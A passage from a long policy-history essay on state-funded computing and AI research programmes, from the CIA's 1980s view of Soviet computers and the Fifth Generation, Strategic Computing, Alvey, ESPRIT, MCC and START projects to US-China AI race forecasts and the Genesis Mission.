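Many Soviet machines were modelled on American ones, so the analysts could often match them directly. An American company had examined a Soviet microprocessor in 1978. However, comparing delivery dates understates the lag of a country that makes only a few of each product. The American company DEC had installed almost 100,000 of its PDP-11 minicomputers by the end of 1981, while Soviet officials hoped to be making 1,000 minicomputers a year by 1982. The CIA thought taking quantity and quality into account would add at least several years to the American lead.

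The CIA's analysts blamed rigid planning that left factories short of critical parts, managers with little reason to take risks, and poor coordination between designers and factories. They also mentioned secrecy, production quotas that took priority over quality, and officials' fear that computers might help opponents of the regime. The analysts used information only up to 1 November 1984, so START was a new test of their explanation. START's researchers ran into the first three problems in Penza and Kiev.

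The CIA expected the Soviet Union to fall further behind for the rest of the 1980s. It was still behind in August 1987, when ministers and leading scientists met at a Moscow newspaper to discuss how to overcome the lag, as Kovalenko (1987) reported in *Computers*. One of them was Pleshakov, the minister who had ordered Penza to resume work on MARS-M. By about 1990, the best tools at Kotov's institute were Western personal computers.

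Individual Soviet designers did better than the overall forecast might suggest. The CIA expected the first Soviet 32-bit minicomputer by the end of 1985 and thought it would be compatible with DEC's software. Kotov's colleagues finished their first full 32-bit Kronos at about that time, and it was not a copy of a DEC machine. However, they lacked a factory that could make it cheaply and in quantity.

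The forecast also depended partly on what Western governments did. The CIA listed only domestic causes, but the United States and its allies restricted computer sales to the Soviet Union, and START had to buy Australian machines for its programmers. The analysts recognised that a complete factory or detailed production methods from the West or Japan could narrow a particular gap, at least for a while. They also saw about an even chance of a Soviet breakthrough in a field such as optical computing, which uses light instead of electric current. Neither rescued Soviet computing, though one outcome can't show that the even odds were wrong.

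This assessment shows that security agencies don't always exaggerate a rival's strength. It doesn't show that they are usually unbiased, and it didn't go against the CIA's interests, since a warning about Western factories and know-how could support tighter export controls. The analysts also believed that the Soviet military had enough computers for its most important projects, so they weren't dismissing the Soviet Union as a military threat. Their work differed from the inflated forecasts about Japan mainly in its method. They compared machines that customers had already received, whereas the American charts of January 1983 largely repeated what Japan hoped to build.

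## What the programmes of the 1980s could and could not steer

Each of the six programmes produced some useful research, and each fell short of the purpose that had persuaded people to pay for it.

| | Fifth Generation | Strategic Computing | Alvey | ESPRIT | MCC | START |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated goal | Parallel computers that reason with knowledge | Machine intelligence in three military systems | Technology for British products that could compete abroad | A larger world market share for European firms | Research that American rivals could share | Original Soviet computers and AI software |
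| Public money at the time | ¥54 billion ($417 million) | Just over $1 billion | £200 million (about $290 million) | About 2.35 billion ECU in two phases (about $2.6 billion) | Little; mostly company money | About 15 million rubles |
| In today's dollars | About $1 billion | About $2.8 billion | About $0.9 billion | About $7 billion | – | No useful conversion |
| Length | 11 years | 10 years | 5 years | 14 years | 17 years | 3 years |
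| Who decided | MITI's committee, then ICOT | DARPA's managers | Officials and company engineers | Twelve large companies and the Commission | Member companies | Academy researchers |
| Met its goal? | Machines yes, applications mostly no | Some parts, not the whole | Research yes, markets no | Cooperation yes, markets no | Research yes, use by members mostly no | Prototypes yes, production no |
| Research that needed the programme | Most of it | Unknown | Probably little in chips | Some | Risky work such as Cyc | Some; MARS was older |
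| Skills and tools left behind | Trained engineers | Speech recognition, chip service, parallel computers | Trained people, contacts | Standards, alliances | A model for later consortia | Some software, experienced researchers |
| Did the field go that way? | No | In parallel hardware, not in AI | No single direction | No single direction | Not in AI | No |

The present-day figures are rough. They use average exchange rates and allow for American consumer prices having nearly tripled since the mid-1980s.

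These budgets were small compared with what a large company spent. IBM spent roughly $5 billion a year on research, development and engineering in the late 1980s. The public money in the table comes to about $4.3 billion over a decade, less than IBM spent in one year. Strategic Computing in its best-funded year equalled between 2 and 3 percent of that annual amount, and the Fifth Generation project averaged under 1 percent. The gap in research was narrower, because much of IBM's money went into ordinary product engineering, but that engineering largely determined which computers people could buy.

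A government could dominate a small field where few others were spending much, as MITI did in parallel logic programming. It had far less influence over ordinary processors.

### Who paid for neural networks

Neural networks eventually became the dominant approach to AI. A neural network consists of many simple units joined by connections, and each connection has a number called a weight. A unit multiplies each incoming signal by the weight of its connection, adds up the results and passes a signal on. A training program shows the network examples and adjusts the weights until its answers improve, so nobody has to write rules for the task.

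In 1957, Frank Rosenblatt of Cornell University invented a way to train neural networks with one layer of weights. Around 1970, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert argued in a book that such networks were hopelessly limited, and nobody yet knew how to train deeper ones. Alspector and Dietterich (2020), in *DARPA's Role in Machine Learning*, hold the book partly responsible for a funding shortage that lasted about 15 years. The three AI departments that DARPA mainly supported had already turned to symbols and rules in the 1960s, according to Cuéllar, Dean and colleagues (2024) in *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives*. DARPA's early money therefore helped steer AI towards the approach that later lost out, mostly by giving a few researchers the freedom to follow their own preferences.

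The revival of neural networks owed more to psychology than to computing programmes. In the late 1970s and early 1980s, the National Science Foundation and the Office of Naval Research paid James McClelland, David Rumelhart and Geoffrey Hinton to model human thinking, according to Stanford HAI's *From Brain to Machine*. According to the Golden Goose Award, which honours odd-sounding research that turned out to matter, the private Sloan Foundation also contributed by bringing Hinton and other young scientists together.

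This work led to backpropagation, a method for training several layers. The program compares the network's answer with the right one, works backwards through the layers to find how much each weight contributed to the error, and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1985) named the navy's research programme on personnel and training and the private System Development Foundation as funders. They did not name DARPA, although Hinton was by then at Carnegie Mellon, one of its favoured universities. Several groups had similar ideas around the same time, so the method would probably have appeared without these grants.

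DARPA became interested in neural networks in 1987. Its Tactical Technology Office, a different office from the one Kahn had run, ordered a national study. Jasper Lupo, the official in charge, listed his reasons in MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *DARPA Neural Network Study* (1989): a conference in San Diego had attracted almost 2,000 people, the armed services were starting neural network projects, and Europe and Japan had begun to promote their own national programmes. Fear of a rival was again part of the argument, although the study also had a serious technical case.

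The panels heard some 250 presentations in five months. One described a neural network of at most 86 units that distinguished sonar echoes of a cylinder from those of a rock. After training on 104 echoes, it identified 90 percent of another 104 correctly, about as well as human operators. Most of the applications ran on cheap personal computers because nobody had funded better machines. MIT Lincoln Laboratory concluded that weak hardware was holding the field back, and warned that without better machines the field would "once again drift off into the wilderness".

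The study suggested spending more than $400 million over eight years, according to The Scientist's *Neural Nets Are Sparking Heated Debates Among Their Enthusiasts*. DARPA began with $33 million for 17 months (Los Angeles Times, *The Nation*, 1988), less than half the suggested annual rate. The Scientist's *Funding Briefs* called it a "seed grant" programme.

DARPA ran the programme for eight years. Alspector and Dietterich write that neural networks proved clearly superior in tests on speech, sonar and the recognition of military targets. Their judgement isn't independent, since Alspector had served on one of the study's panels and DARPA supported the article. But they also acknowledge that theoretical work from this period led to support vector machines, a rival way of sorting examples into classes that had firmer mathematics behind it. In the 1990s, these and other statistical methods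 overtook neural networks. Ordinary processors also overtook the special chips that DARPA's researchers and Intel had built for neural networks, much as they had overtaken ICOT's machines.

### Japan's second attempt and Canada's small one

MITI chose neural networks as part of its Real World Computing programme, which replaced the Fifth Generation project in 1992 and ran for ten years. Early proposals put its cost at $30 million to $40 million a year, about the same as the Fifth Generation project. Kahaner (1992) describes MITI's aim as a flexible combination of massively parallel computing, optical computing, neural computing and logic programming. The planners had learned from the earlier criticism and deliberately left the detailed targets open.

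In other respects they changed less. Treleaven thought the new plan would be nearly identical to the old one if neural networks replaced logic. Fifty-four laboratories took part, most of them from 16 Japanese companies. By the final exhibition, Computerworld's *Japan RWC Project offers glimpses into IT future* described products with "intelligent" hardware and software, as well as advances in parallel and distributed computing.

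Japan's government backed neural networks twenty years before they became the dominant approach in AI, yet the decisive work still happened elsewhere. This is evidence that picking the right technology was not enough, but it is fairly weak, since neural networks were one of four technologies MITI backed and never received the whole budget.

The decisive work came from Canada. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) started its Artificial Intelligence, Robotics & Society programme in 1983, and Hinton moved to Toronto in 1987 partly because CIFAR offered him a fellowship. In 2004 Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, David Fleet and others persuaded the institute to support a new programme on neural computation and perception (CIFAR, 2024). Governments, universities and private donors fund CIFAR. It supported researchers who already had university posts and brought them together, without trying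 to design a machine.

Hinton told Canadian Healthcare Technology (2019) that he would never have moved to Canada without CIFAR, and that CIFAR deserved credit for funding many of the country's biggest AI breakthroughs. He had reason to praise CIFAR because he was a fellow there for many years, but he was also in a good position to know why he moved.

Neural networks also had private support when funding was scarce. A group at the American telephone company AT&T used them to read handwritten characters in the 1990s. DARPA returned to the field in 2009 with a deep learning programme. In 2012, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton at the University of Toronto won by a large margin in the ImageNet contest, in which programs sort photographs into 1,000 categories.

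Cuéllar and colleagues credit this breakthrough less to new algorithms than to computers that were 10,000 times faster and to 10,000 times more labelled data, most of it from the web. Much of the speed came from graphics chips developed mainly for video games. Gaines was right in 1984 that consumers would drive the chip industry, but the machines they paid for made machine learning practical, not rule-based AI.

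### How much the state money mattered

Public money was important at nearly every stage of this history, supporting DARPA's tests, much of CIFAR's work and the psychologists behind backpropagation. Government research also helped create the conditions neural networks needed. The web runs on the internet, which grew out of a DARPA network. MOSIS, DARPA's chip service, made early versions of a graphics processor called the Geometry Engine, according to *ARPA and SCI*, a review of Roland and Shiman's history. Nobody at MOSIS was trying to help neural networks, which at the time needed far more computing power than anyone could supply.

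A bigger neural network programme in 1988 therefore probably would not have brought the breakthrough forward by much. With $400 million, DARPA would probably have bought more specialised chips, and ordinary processors would have overtaken those too. A bigger programme might still have trained more researchers and kept more of them in the field during the 1990s. For that reason, even a small programme was worth having.

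Having several funders with different purposes helped neural networks survive. A navy office interested in training, a private foundation, a telephone company and a Canadian institute were unlikely to all lose interest in the same year. If one agency had controlled all AI research money in 1985, it would very likely have put most of it into expert systems, as most experts would have advised.

This kind of history makes small grants look more effective than they were. Over the same thirty years, ordinary grants also paid for many ideas that went nowhere, and nobody traces the funding of those ideas because they have been forgotten. To show that scattered grants do better than large programmes, one would have to compare the successes of each with the total money spent on it, including the money spent on failures.

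### What the consortium statistics add

Branstetter and Sakakibara come closer to that kind of comparison, at least for joint research. Their 2002 study covers nearly all the research consortia that the Japanese government sponsored from 1980 to 1992, about 145 of which had enough data to use. Staff at the patent office matched each consortium's aims to patent classes. The economists then counted the patents each member took out in those classes before, during and after the project.

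Members might have patented more only because they were strong companies or because their field was growing, so Branstetter and Sakakibara also counted the patents of similar companies that had not joined. In the test that best allows for lasting differences between companies, membership raised the number of American patents a company obtained in the field by about 5 percent. In their 1998 study, they had instead estimated the effect of each extra consortium a company joined in a year, and found that it raised the company's patents per research dollar by 4 to 8 percent.

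The timing of the patents suggests that some companies held ideas back. Members' advantage over non-members in patenting shrank from the fourth to the eighth year, when most projects were ending, and then grew strongly. Until 1990 many consortia had to own the patents that came directly out of their work, so a company could profit by waiting until the project was over to patent its ideas. Alternatively, companies may have needed a few years to develop what they had learned.

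Some kinds of consortium did better than others. The estimates imply these differences for a typical step (one standard deviation) up each scale:

| Feature of the consortium | Change in patents | How firm the result is |
|---|---|---|
| Members already hold patents in similar fields | About 14% more | Holds in all the main tests |
| Members sell more of the same products | About 8% fewer | Disappears in the strictest test |
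| Research is more basic | Roughly a third more | Strong, but from only about 50 consortia |

Branstetter and Sakakibara found that the size of a consortium's budget made little difference, and they conclude that its design seems to matter more. They admit that they had poor data on how much each company spent, which could hide a real effect of budget size.

Patents don't show whether anyone wanted the technology. The Fifth Generation project had two of the features associated with success, since it did basic research and brought together companies with similar skills. It also cost more than five times as much as the average consortium, yet few people used the machines it produced. A government that follows these findings can expect somewhat more research from its consortia, but it could still choose a technology that fails in the market.

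Managers also reported modest benefits in Sakakibara's survey of senior research managers, which drew 398 responses and is summarised in *Strategic Research Partnerships in Japan*. They valued consortia for training and greater awareness of research rather than for products, and did not think consortia were critical to their competitive position. Sakakibara also found no clear link between whether an industry had consortia and how competitive it was.

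Her figures for the VLSI project, often seen as the great success, show what happens when companies do want a technology. She counts the project from 1975 to 1985 and puts its cost at ¥130 billion, of which the government paid 22 percent, or about ¥29 billion. Other accounts give almost exactly the same figure for the government's contribution in the first four years alone. If both figures are right, the companies went on to spend nearly ¥60 billion more without further public money, while ICOT's companies did nothing similar.

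### When five parts must all work

Some plans required much more than a 5 percent improvement, because several inventions had to be ready at the same time. In a hypothetical case, a ministry wants a machine that interprets speech at international meetings. It needs a faster chip, a parallel computer, a speech recogniser, a translation program and a way to combine them. Each has a 70 percent chance of being ready on time. If the chances are independent, as in the earlier robot vehicle example, the whole machine has about a 17 percent chance of being ready on time (0.7^5 ≈ 0.17).

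"Independent" means that success with one part does not change the chances of success with the others. In practice, success in the different parts often depends on a shared cause. Suppose there is an even chance that the whole field is ready for rapid progress. If it is, each part has a 95 percent chance of success, and if it isn't, each has only a 45 percent chance. Each part's overall chance is still 70 percent, but the chance that all five succeed rises to about 40 percent. The ministry's project would then tend either to succeed completely or to fail badly.

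Parts can also compete with each other. If the chip team hires the best engineers away from the recogniser team, the recogniser is more likely to fail when the chip succeeds, and the true figure is below 17 percent.

Funding backup teams helps a lot. If the ministry pays two teams for each part, and each team independently has a 70 percent chance of success, at least one of them succeeds 91 percent of the time. All five parts are then ready in about 62 percent of cases, at roughly double the cost. But this works only if the teams try different methods, because two teams with the same mistaken idea will probably both fail.

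The planners of Strategic Computing expected faster computers to bring advances in AI, but progress in AI depended less on hardware than they had hoped. The faster computers arrived, but *ARPA and SCI* reports that the expert systems did not scale up to use them. Adding rules made a system harder to maintain, and faster hardware did not help connect its symbols to camera images.

### Why the programmes fell short

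Logic programming was the wrong technology for governments to choose, and expert systems largely were too, but no alternative was obviously better in 1982. Neural networks would have disappointed anyone who wanted a translator or a robot scout within ten years. The planners' more avoidable mistake was to promise a date for something that, as McCarthy had warned, still needed discoveries.

Defenders of the programmes often say they needed more time, and for some projects this has turned out to be right. The slow, easily confused vehicles of the 1980s led, through DARPA's robot car races in the 2000s, to the driverless taxis now on American roads. *ARPA and SCI* treats the vehicles as direct ancestors of the races. ICOT has not had the same result, despite the extra time. In 1992 Bibel put the economic impact of the Fifth Generation project at close to zero but expected that it would probably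 become enormous in the long run, which has not happened in the more than thirty years since.

Bad management was probably not the main reason the six programmes had trouble getting results into use, though participants tend to prefer that explanation, perhaps because it puts no blame on their technology. MITI followed a fixed plan, DARPA kept changing its approach, companies shaped ESPRIT, and START's researchers largely managed themselves. If management had been the main problem, at least one of these approaches should have done much better. *ARPA and SCI* goes further and argues that the people had little to do with the failures, since no administrator could fix a technical problem such as a robot hitting a tree. That is too strong, because good management made a difference to projects that were already possible. The navy's planning software worked partly because its developers sat with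 the officers who used it, and Martin Marietta's milestones kept new ideas out of its vehicle.

A fourth view is that nobody meant the grand goals literally. Bibel writes that the public mistook a vision of knowledge engineering for ICOT's final targets. Donahue, in *The Next Generation Computer*, argues that American visitors judged the Japanese project by their own idea of AI and missed the Japanese interest in how computers would fit into society and the economy. The Good Science Project suggests that Cooper knew how uncertain research was when he promised Congress specific applications. When Roland and Shiman asked DARPA staff to name one document about the agency's programme that could be taken at face value, nobody could think of one.

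This clearly has some merit, and it explains why many insiders were less disappointed than outsiders. But it helps the programmes' case less than their defenders suppose. Congress had no way of knowing which promises to discount, and engineers had to work to the dates whether or not Cooper believed in them. If officials don't mean what a plan says, legislators don't steer the programme by approving it.

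The AI systems failed mainly because the discoveries they needed had not been made. This was a less important problem for Alvey's chips and MARS-M, which engineers knew how to build, but customers, factories or managers had no strong reason to adopt the results.

### The case that the money was well spent

A research programme can be worth its cost even if it misses its goal, because one project in twenty can pay for the other nineteen if its results are valuable enough. Of the 1980s programmes, Strategic Computing has the strongest claim to have been worth its cost by this standard.

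Its supporters usually start with DART, the military logistics software. The claim that DART repaid DARPA's AI spending comes from Victor Reis, DARPA's director at the time. *ARPA and SCI* traces it to a 2002 article, which reports him as saying DART had paid back thirty years of AI investment within a few months. Reis was well placed to know but hardly neutral, and the quotation gives no figure for the savings. According to the review, the payback he described may reflect how wasteful military logistics had been as much as how valuable DART was.

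Speech recognition makes a better case because people could buy the results. James and Janet Baker founded Dragon Systems in 1982. DARPA gave the small company a series of contracts from 1986, and in 1997 Dragon released a program that could take dictation at a natural pace with a 23,000-word vocabulary. According to the National Research Council, Dragon and IBM together sold more than 75,000 copies of their dictation software by the end of that year, and analysts expected a world market of $4 billion by 2001. DARPA also ran yearly tests in which every group tried its system on the same recordings. Groups, including some from Britain and France that DARPA didn't fund, quickly copied whatever worked best, though critics thought the tests discouraged unusual ideas.

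If a speech market of that size gave its users a benefit of $1 billion a year beyond what they paid, Strategic Computing could have covered its entire cost by bringing that market forward by about a year. This is a rough calculation based on a forecast, and IBM might have made some of the same progress anyway, since it had kept up its own speech research when DARPA stopped paying in the 1970s. Still, a decade of contracts and shared tests could plausibly have saved a year. If we also count the chip service, the parallel computers and a small share of the credit for driverless cars, the programme more likely than not repaid its $1 billion.

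The same argument is harder to make for the others. Supporters of ESPRIT can point to its standards and to results that reached products, but nobody measured what those were worth, and the programme cost more than twice as much public money. For the Fifth Generation project and Alvey, most of the return must have come through trained people, and that could have been enough. If an engineer trained at ICOT was worth an extra $50,000 a year to an employer for twenty years, 417 such engineers would have repaid the project, without counting interest. ICOT may well have trained that many people, but nobody has shown that the training was worth that much or that it required building five models of a parallel computer.

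## Forecasts of an AI race with China since 2024

In November 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress called for a national programme to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any mental work at least as well as people. The commission cited competition with China as its reason, much as DARPA's director had cited competition with Japan in 1983. Chinese models have since come closer to American ones than many experts expected in early 2024. But the commission offered no evidence that China's government was trying to build AGI, and analysts of Chinese policy mostly describe other aims.

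### The commission's recommendation

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission asked Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" AGI. The government would sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The defence secretary would give AI equipment a "DX" rating, which obliges suppliers to fill orders for it before others. Martina and Tong (2024), in *U.S. Government Commission Pushes Manhattan Project-Style AI Initiative*, noted that the commission gave no specific investment strategies.

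The goal was also unclear. The commission defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than" people in all cognitive domains, but added that these systems would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. A system that only equalled the best experts would meet the first criterion but not the second, so it would be hard to tell when anyone had won the race.

USCC's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), a chapter of the same report, sets out the commissioners' evidence about China. Two months after Google's AlphaGo program beat the top Chinese player at the board game Go in 2017, China's cabinet, the State Council, published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. In 2024 the premier announced an "AI+" initiative to spread AI through the economy. The chapter also covers chip subsidies, data centres and military uses. This evidence shows that China wanted to be strong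 in AI, but none of it concerns a project to build AGI. Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, nevertheless told Reuters that China was "racing towards AGI".

Some of the commission's evidence pointed the other way. It wrote that the United States led in AI models, advanced chips and total computing power, and it cited researchers who found that most of China's "guidance funds", which mix state and private capital, fell short of their goals. The chapter probably did not get a careful technical review, since it mentions "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed.

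### The comparison with the Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project built the first atomic bombs between 1942 and 1945. It cost about $2 billion, or somewhat over $30 billion in today's money, and no private company would have paid for it. By contrast, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent more than $200 billion on data centres and other equipment in 2024 without a comparable government programme, so public contracts might have replaced some of that private money.

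The proposal had a better technical basis than the plans of 1983. McCarthy had warned in 1984 that AI needed discoveries nobody could schedule. By 2024, companies had been improving AI for years by training larger neural networks on more data with more computing power. A government could speed that up by paying for chips and electricity, even if nobody could promise a date for AGI.

American leaders started the Manhattan Project because they feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb, but Allied investigators later found that German physicists had not come close. The United States was then the only country with the bomb for just four years, until the Soviet Union, with help from spies, tested its own in 1949.

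The commission soon moved on to other proposals. Two commissioners discussed the AGI programme with Axios (2025) in February, but by November they were asking for a quantum technology initiative and changes to AI chip export controls (Breaking Defense, 2025). The two technology chapters of USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) cover China's use of data and its bid to control every layer of AI technology, from chips to models. The government's Genesis Mission, which has also drawn comparisons with the Manhattan Project, focuses on using AI in science.

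### What China's government is doing

China's government spends heavily on what AI companies need. USCC estimates that state-led investment in semiconductors since 2014 may have reached $197.5 billion. In June 2024, a Chinese official said the state had put about $6.2 billion into a national network of data centres, and other investors, including private ones, had added more than $28.4 billion. At least 16 local governments gave companies coupons for cheap computing.

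The House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on China reported in November 2026 that state investment funds and state-owned shareholders were also helping leading Chinese developers survive heavy losses.

But companies build the models. About 50 Chinese companies were doing so in mid-2024, so many that the head of Baidu, one of the largest, complained of wasted computing power. Lin (2026) notes in *Forged in a Knife Fight* that practically every congressional briefing on Chinese AI mentions the 2030 plan, but Lin emphasizes the brutal competition between Chinese companies. Yu (2026), in *China's Approach to AI*, calls the arrangement "managed pluralism". MITI chose a programming style and had one institute build machines for it, whereas Beijing pays for much of the infrastructure but lets companies compete over the design of the models.

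The Chinese government places much tighter controls on what the models may say. According to USCC, a company must test its model on 20,000 to 70,000 questions and submit 5,000 to 10,000 questions that the model will refuse to answer. About half of the submitted questions concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party.

Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told the House select committee in April that Chinese policymakers wanted to use AI as a powerful tool and were not aiming for AGI (Chan, 2026). Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* also describes China as competing mainly on deployment.

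*Two Loops* (2026), a paper by the USCC's own staff, warns that Chinese factories can run open models on fairly modest hardware and collect data from using them, which China can then use to improve its industrial AI. If so, limiting China's access to the best chips may not prevent it from gaining an advantage in manufacturing. This is a serious concern, but a crash programme to build AGI would do little to address it.

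Some Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, say they want to build AGI. The Chinese government could also have a secret project that public documents would not reveal. But if Congress is to fund a race to AGI, it should have some evidence that China is racing too.

### How far behind are Chinese models?

Many of the best Chinese models have open weights, which means anyone can download the trained network and test it. In 1982, nobody could test ICOT's machine because it did not exist.

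*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each open model's lag as the number of days between the first time a publicly available closed model reached the same score on a common index and the release of the open model's weights. DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese model that surprised many Americans in January 2025, was 130 days behind. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. By 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag had grown to 93 days simply because 29 days had passed. The best American open model was 177 days behind.

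Other measurements give somewhat longer lags. The research group Epoch AI finds an average lag of four months since January 2026, compared with three months in its earlier estimate. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones. Private tests are harder to prepare for, since developers can train a model on public questions, even by accident.

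A lag of a few months can mean a large difference in ability when models improve quickly. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares models by the length of task they can finish, measured by how long a skilled person would need. On this scale, open models are about 4.4 months behind closed ones. The task length for closed models doubles every 5.5 months, so the lag is 0.8 doublings, and closed models can finish tasks about 1.74 (2^0.8) times as long. If the best closed model can finish twelve-hour tasks, the best open one can finish tasks of about seven hours.

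These studies compare open models with closed ones, so they only roughly compare China with the United States. The best closed models are American and the best open ones Chinese, but companies in either country may have stronger unreleased models. A gap of three to six months in general ability at the end of 2026 seems a reasonable estimate, with longer gaps on some tests.

### Scoring the forecasts

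*Innovation Ecosystems Theory Revisited* (Arenal, Armuña et al., 2025) quotes one of the best-known early warnings, made in 2017 by Eric Schmidt, then Alphabet's executive chairman. The USCC cites two estimates from early 2024, one from industry insiders who spoke to the *New York Times* and one from Joe Tsai, chairman of the Chinese company Alibaba.

| Date | Forecast or estimate | Result for general-purpose models |
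|---|---|---|
| November 2017 | Schmidt: China level by 2020, better by 2025, dominant by 2030 | Wrong for 2020 and 2025; 2030 still open |
| February 2024 | Industry insiders: China at least a year behind | Slightly too long |
| April 2024 | Tsai: China at least two years behind | Much too long |
| November 2024 | USCC: the United States leads in models | Right, and still right in December 2026 |
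| November 2026 | House committees: China no longer safely six months behind in cybersecurity | Lag about right, but not a safe one |

The 2024 estimates can be tested because each implies a date when Chinese models should have reached the American level of that spring. Tsai's estimate implied 2026 at the earliest. But according to *How far behind is open-source AI?*, DeepSeek V3 matched Claude 3 Opus, a leading American model from March 2024, in under ten months. Tsai may have had reasons not to advertise Chinese strength to Washington, but American insiders also expected China to take longer.

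Experts had underestimated Chinese technology before. When the United States cut the phone maker Huawei off from Google's version of Android in 2019, leading American technology publications feared irreparable harm to the company, and critics dismissed its replacement software. By 2024, more than 900 million devices used that software. Much of the progress in AI came from scaling up a known method. The common view that Chinese companies could scale up existing inventions but seldom made breakthroughs was therefore a poor reason to expect a long American lead in AI, even if it was true.

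The House committees' claim about cybersecurity is harder to judge. It rests partly on an American developer's report in September 2026 that a new open model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview, an American model from five months earlier. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a slightly longer lag for Zhipu's GLM-5.3. Both figures are close to the six months that the committees reject. But the committees are right that such a lag provides little safety, because anyone can download the model and remove its safeguards for a few thousand dollars.

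### What has changed since the 1980s

American observers still sometimes treat Chinese announcements as proof of ability. In 2021 a Beijing institute released WuDao 2.0, which had ten times as many parameters (adjustable numbers) as OpenAI's GPT-3, and *Forbes* called it a "bigger, stronger, faster AI". Helen Toner, Jenny Xiao and Jeffrey Ding later pointed out that extra parameters do not make a model better without matching increases in data and computing power. Talk of a single race also lumps together several kinds of competition, much as American officials once lumped supercomputers together with the Fifth Generation project. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* discusses these kinds of competition separately.

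Many people who warn about China still have something to gain. The commission's programme would have paid AI and data-centre companies. In the same month, OpenAI's chief lobbyist warned in Washington of a "compute gap", although the commission found that the United States led in computing power. The phrase recalls the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians wrongly claimed that the Soviet Union had more long-range missiles. The developer that reported on the hacking ability of Zhipu's model also competes with Chinese models, though a US government institute separately ranked Zhipu's as the most capable open model for cyberattacks.

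Researchers can now check such claims within weeks, which is a major improvement but may not last. Fedasiuk (2026), in *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier*, expects China to stop releasing its most powerful models for free download. That has not happened yet, as Kimi K3.1 Pro came out a month later. However, Li (2026), in *US-China AI rivalry, part 2*, reports that Beijing is considering controls on model weights, training data and chip designs.

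Tests also can't show how a company made its model. The House committees say federal investigations found that major Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs of American models and copy their abilities through distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Brookings considers these campaigns serious but argues that they can't fully explain China's progress, because distillation improves a model only to a limited extent and Chinese laboratories have published real innovations.

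The case for a Manhattan Project for AI depends partly on how much China relies on copying. If Chinese companies rely heavily on American outputs, a faster American programme would also help them unless the laboratories prevented the copying. If they rely mostly on their own research, better security would slow them down less.

### Does talk of a race cause the race?

Critics of race talk argue that if the United States announces a race for decisive power, China has little choice but to join. There is some evidence that American policy has this kind of effect. MERICS, a German research institute on China, writes that Chinese policy documents used to call for international cooperation on AI, but many in China wanted to make the industry sanction-proof after the United States began to constrain it. In April 2025, Xi Jinping called for a nationwide mobilisation for self-reliance. The USCC itself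 wrote that export controls had spurred China's chip industry to develop faster.

However, this evidence is more about export controls, which did real damage to Chinese companies, than about speeches or recommendations. China had also launched a large state technology programme in 1986 and published its AI plan in 2017, five years before the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips. American policy probably made China's existing effort more urgent and more focused on independence.

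People who think the danger is real can argue that reacting late is expensive. The House intelligence committee warned about equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE in 2012, but small American carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The House committees fear the same will happen with Chinese AI models, which are harder to trace because companies can rename them and build them into other products. They also cite break-ins at South Korean banks this autumn, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool with a DeepSeek model.

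Caution about Chinese open models also has drawbacks, because American companies use them for being cheap and easy to adapt, and the best American alternative is about three months further behind. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban this summer and decided against it. *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI* (Magnier, 2026) reports that some witnesses at a House hearing in June warned about Chinese technology theft, while others cautioned against broad anti-China measures.

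The best argument for treating even a three-month lead as important is that AI may speed up AI research. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* describes this possibility as central to the current debate over chip controls. Suppose the leading country's models double the speed of its research, while its rival continues at the old speed. After three months, the leader has done six months of work at the old speed, so its lead has grown from three months to six. If the rival can copy the new models or soon gets the same speed-up, much of that advantage disappears.

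This argument holds even if China's government isn't pursuing AGI, since Chinese companies could take the lead without a state plan. That makes it a better reason for concern than the one the commission gave in 2024. It supports protecting American models from theft and testing Chinese ones closely, both of which cost much less than a crash programme. The case for a crash programme depends on whether public money would speed up American companies that are already investing heavily, which the commission did not try to estimate.

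## Public computing programmes for AI today

The US government has chosen to help scientists use AI rather than run a crash programme to build AGI. Its main effort, the Genesis Mission, gives research teams money, AI tools and time on supercomputers. Much of this is public compute, meaning computing power that a government owns or pays for and allots to researchers or firms. A smaller American programme, the National AI Research Resource, also serves universities, and Europe and Britain have their own programmes. Private companies spend so much more on computing that none of these programmes can do much to change how the leading AI models develop. But the programmes can give scientists access to machines they couldn't otherwise afford, and can fund work that companies have little reason to do.

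### What the Genesis Mission is for

President Trump signed the order creating the Genesis Mission on 24 November 2025 and put the Department of Energy (DOE) in charge. DOE runs 17 national laboratories, which have particle accelerators, large scientific datasets and some of the world's fastest supercomputers. Officials compared the mission's scale to that of the Manhattan Project and Apollo (McKenzie, 2025, *Trump Administration Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Boost Science through AI*).

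The Genesis Mission's goal is for American research to become twice as productive, and to have twice the impact, in ten years. That would take growth of about 7 percent a year, but there is no agreed way to measure scientific productivity. The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) instead gives the aim as doubling the country's research output, which is easier because a country can raise output just by spending more. Nextgov's *Energy expects Genesis Mission will double R&D productivity in coming decade* (2026) reports that Darío Gil, the DOE under secretary who directs the mission, listed many possible measures, including the creation of advanced AI models for science. But scientists might not get much more done with a new model.

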